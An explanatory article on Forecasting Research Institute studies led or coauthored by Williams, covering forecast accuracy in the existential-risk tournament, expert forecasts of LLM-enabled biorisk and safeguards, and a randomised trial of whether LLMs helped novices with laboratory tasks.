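By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. It published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending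 the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across this question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected lower green hydrogen prices and more carbon dioxide capture from the air by 2024 than actually occurred.

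The institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' errors on AI are therefore little reason to trust the more worried experts about extinction, and the near-term results do little to settle the disagreement over engineered pathogens.

Williams had expected two of the biological questions to resolve in 2024, one on malaria deaths and the other on mRNA vaccines for diseases other than COVID-19. The institute's summary gives no result for either. It does not mention Williams, and there is no evidence that she took part in the accuracy check. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two by then.

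## What did the 2025 study led by Williams find, and what is Williams's role now?

The XPT covered biological disasters in general, and only seven biorisk experts completed its second survey. Williams's next large project had a narrower focus and involved many more specialists. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked them how much large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might raise the risk of people causing an epidemic, and how much safeguards would lower it again.

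### Who took part and who wrote it

The survey included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. TIME reports that it took place between December 2024 and February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, says the experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

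This group was better qualified than the XPT's biorisk experts, most of whom were graduate students, and 78% of its members had a doctorate. But people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than most biologists do, and the summary does not give separate forecasts for each kind of recruit.

Williams is the first of thirteen authors. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, is second, and Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock are last. In many sciences the first author does most of the work and the last authors supervise it, which would fit Karger's and Tetlock's senior posts at the institute. This is only a convention, so the order of names is not proof of who designed the questions, ran the survey or wrote the text.

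### The risk with and without AI progress

The study relies on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event happens or some policy is in place. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They gave one forecast with no assumptions, then others assuming that LLMs had gained one of thirteen abilities by early 2026. One ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a person or AI model solves practical problems in virology experiments. Another was enabling a given share of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

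| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA synthesis screening | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% means about one such epidemic every 330 years, while 1.5% means one every 67 years. Even if each killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise from 300 deaths a year to 1,500.

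The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but its summary gives no figures for them. In the XPT, the two groups had given very different estimates of the risk of extinction from pathogens but much closer estimates for less deadly outcomes, so it isn't surprising that they roughly agreed about a smaller disaster only a few years away.

If one person's answers are consistent, their overall risk estimate is an average of the risk if AI passes the test and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely they think each is. Someone who gave both median forecasts, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes, could put the chance of AI passing at no more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, even if there were no risk otherwise. They must therefore have thought the VCT result unlikely by early 2026. The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough check, but it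 agrees with what participants said about timing.

The increase doesn't measure the effect of the one ability alone. An AI system that matched expert virologists by early 2026 would also be a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, and an expert might raise the forecast for that reason. Adding up the increases for several abilities therefore wouldn't give a correct total.

### The virology test

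Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that, because the experts attached so much risk to this result, the researchers ran a baselining study, which measures how well people do on a test so that AI can be compared with them. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached the threshold by April 2025, about two months after the forecasts. AI had probably also met another of the forecasting study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

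Participants underestimated AI, as those in the XPT had. But some of their error may have come from misjudging the virologists. The researchers measured the virologist teams after the survey, so participants had to guess how well the best team would do as well as how fast AI would improve.

The experts' mistake about timing doesn't show whether 1.5% was too high or too low. If they understood what the test demanded and were wrong only about the speed of progress, their estimate still applies and the risk arrived years earlier than they expected. But they may have imagined that only a far more capable system could pass, one that could also guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. In that case, o3 passed because the test was easier than they thought, and their 1.5% estimate is for a more powerful system.

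Press coverage favoured the first reading. Perrigo (2025) reported in *In the Loop*, an item in TIME's 28 July issue, that recent developments in AI could mean human-caused pandemics were five times more likely than a year earlier. This assumes the experts would stand by their conditional forecast now that the condition had come true. But they had answered before o3 was tested, and had compared the risk in two possible versions of 2028, not the risk in 2025 with the risk in 2024.

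### What safeguards might do

For the influenza scenarios, participants also considered two kinds of protection. One was requiring the most advanced models to have closed weights, together with safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone who can download them can run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards. The other was laws in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA to screen both customers and orders, much as Williams had recommended for the US in 2023.

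With both measures in place, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The measures also brought the forecast close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesise the virus.

The result is good evidence that experts think the danger is manageable, but weaker evidence of what a real law would achieve, because participants had to guess how well companies would obey it. The patchy record of voluntary screening is not encouraging. Keeping weights closed may be harder still, since one capable open model could be enough to get around the rule.

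### How far to trust the numbers

The forecasts are almost impossible to check. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 98.5% under the higher forecast of 1.5% and 99.7% under the lower forecast of 0.3%, so a year without one would do almost nothing to show which forecast was right. The conditional forecasts are even harder to test, because most describe situations that may never arise. The institute said in its blog post on the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that it was working on better methods for forecasting unlikely events.

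No one seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the study, but there were already reasons for caution. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that appeared as the survey was starting, argued that researchers need both a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test it. It found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and openness. The experts Williams surveyed had little other evidence to draw on. Asking 46 of them gives a better picture of informed opinion than asking one or two, but they may all make the same mistakes if they rely on the same limited evidence.

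Righetti (2025) took a different approach in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considered only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and built his estimate from the separate steps that would lead to an epidemic. He put the annual risk at 0.15%, rising to 1% if AI gave substantial help with both the laboratory work and the planning. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

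Both studies therefore find that AI could multiply the risk by between five and seven. Their agreement is less reassuring because the studies were not fully independent. Righetti was the second author of Williams's study, and she and the institute helped to run the forecasting survey for his report. The reviewers were also responding to his analysis, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. His own range for the higher risk was 0.15% to 13%, which better reflects how uncertain these estimates are.

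### Whether AI helps novices

Some direct evidence came from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use LLMs available in summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most respondents expected the LLMs to help a good deal more than they did.

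| | Novices completing all three core tasks, internet only | Novices completing all three core tasks, internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the furthest out, and the biosecurity experts fell between them and the superforecasters. The groups were small, and no comparison between them reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the ranking held in more than three-quarters of the samples the team redrew from its data.

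The trial does not rule out a modest benefit from LLMs, because the percentages correspond to only about five successes in one group and four in the other. By a rough calculation, the true improvement could be six or seven percentage points, enough to double the success rate. The 15-point improvement implied by the median forecasts is harder to reconcile with the result.

Before hearing the result, the median respondent gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

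These answers are also a useful check on the 2025 study. The institute collected them after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists on the VCT. If respondents had agreed with the earlier experts about what that result meant, their median should have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%, especially since the new question was slightly broader. It also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, not just those killing at least 100,000 people, and explicitly included accidents. The comparison is imperfect because 30 of the 77 respondents were superforecasters, and some respondents may not have known about the VCT result or may have counted on safeguards already in place. Still, the answers are a reason to doubt that experts as a whole thought the risk had risen fivefold.

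Practical skill seems to matter more to forecasters than test scores. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. If a quarter of the novices with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecast of a large outbreak rose to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. That is close to the 1.25% from the 2025 study, where experts imagined AI enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The trial's tasks are only part of the work of synthesis, but most respondents thought that success at the tasks and success at synthesis would go together.

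Results from computer-based tests are more worrying than those from the laboratory trial. Scale Labs, the research group of the AI company Scale, worked with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley and found that novices with LLMs consistently did better on biology tasks than novices limited to internet search. On several tests, the novices with LLMs also outscored trained experts. The two findings are compatible because a model may give a beginner the knowledge to answer a question on a screen but not the manual skill and experience that laboratory work requires. One of the main disagreements among experts about biorisk is how much of that skill a beginner can do without.

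The laboratory trial is already dated, since its models are more than a year old. Respondents expected the success rate for novices using LLMs to rise only slowly, to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Forecasters badly misjudged the VCT, so another trial would be more useful than these predictions.

### Later work and current role

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which several leading AI models update their estimates of catastrophic risks, including biorisk, every week. The institute also asks the models how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, the same kind of question Williams put to people. It is still uncertain whether AI can answer these conditional questions well. Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists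 conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The project's page links to the 2025 study as related research but lists no authors for AIRO, so there is no basis for crediting Williams with any of it.

Williams's last confirmed work with the institute is the article on the laboratory trial that she wrote with Jamie Parry, Zack Devlin-Foltz and Matt Reynolds. The institute had published it by April 2026. The article doesn't list job titles, and it is unclear whether she is still at the institute or what position she holds.
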